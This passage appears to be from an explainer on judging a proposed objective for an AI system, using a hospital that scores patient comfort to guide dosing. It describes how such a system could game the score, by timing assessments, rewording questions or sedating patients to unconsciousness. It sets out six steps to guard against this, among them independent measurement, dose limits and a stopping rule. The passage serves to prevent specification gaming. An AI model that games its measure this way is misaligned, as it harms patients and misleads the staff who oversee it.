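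These calculations require some idea of the true utility function, which designers lack. But a rough estimate may be enough. An objective that counted happiness twice as heavily as beauty scored about 2.2 higher than one that maximised happiness alone, and only 0.17 lower than one with exactly the right weights. In that case, including beauty at all would be worth much more than perfecting the weights.

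### Judging a proposed objective

Suppose the hospital is again considering the comfort score as the system's objective. It could judge the proposal in six steps.

1. List what makes the outcome good, and mark what the objective includes. On the ward, comfort and alertness make the outcome good. The score is neither, so both are at risk.

2. List the ways in which the system could raise the objective, and ask whether each would work if the good stayed the same. Timing the assessments and rewording the question would. The hospital can remove both by having a nurse from another ward ask a fixed question at random times. If staff are unsure about some other method, they can try it on randomly chosen patients and see whether comfort changes with the score.

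3. Examine the options that score highest, not the typical ones. At a very high dose, a patient is comfortable but unconscious. The hospital can add an alertness score from a few simple questions. With the earlier figures for each dose, and accurate scores, the medium dose then comes out best unless comfort counts more than eight times as heavily as alertness, so the exact weights hardly matter.

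4. Allow for error at the top. A second nurse can reassess the patients under the best-scoring plans, and the hospital should expect the new scores to be lower.

5. Compare the likely result with doing nothing and with paying for better measurement. A rough objective may be worth pursuing on a ward where many patients are in severe pain, but not on one where nearly everyone is already comfortable and awake.

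6. Set the limits in advance. The hospital can restrict the system to doses that its doctors already prescribe and keep the telephone survey out of the objective. It can also agree to stop if scores rise for two months while the survey results do not. If it later gives the system a new drug or lets it schedule assessments, it should start again from step 2.
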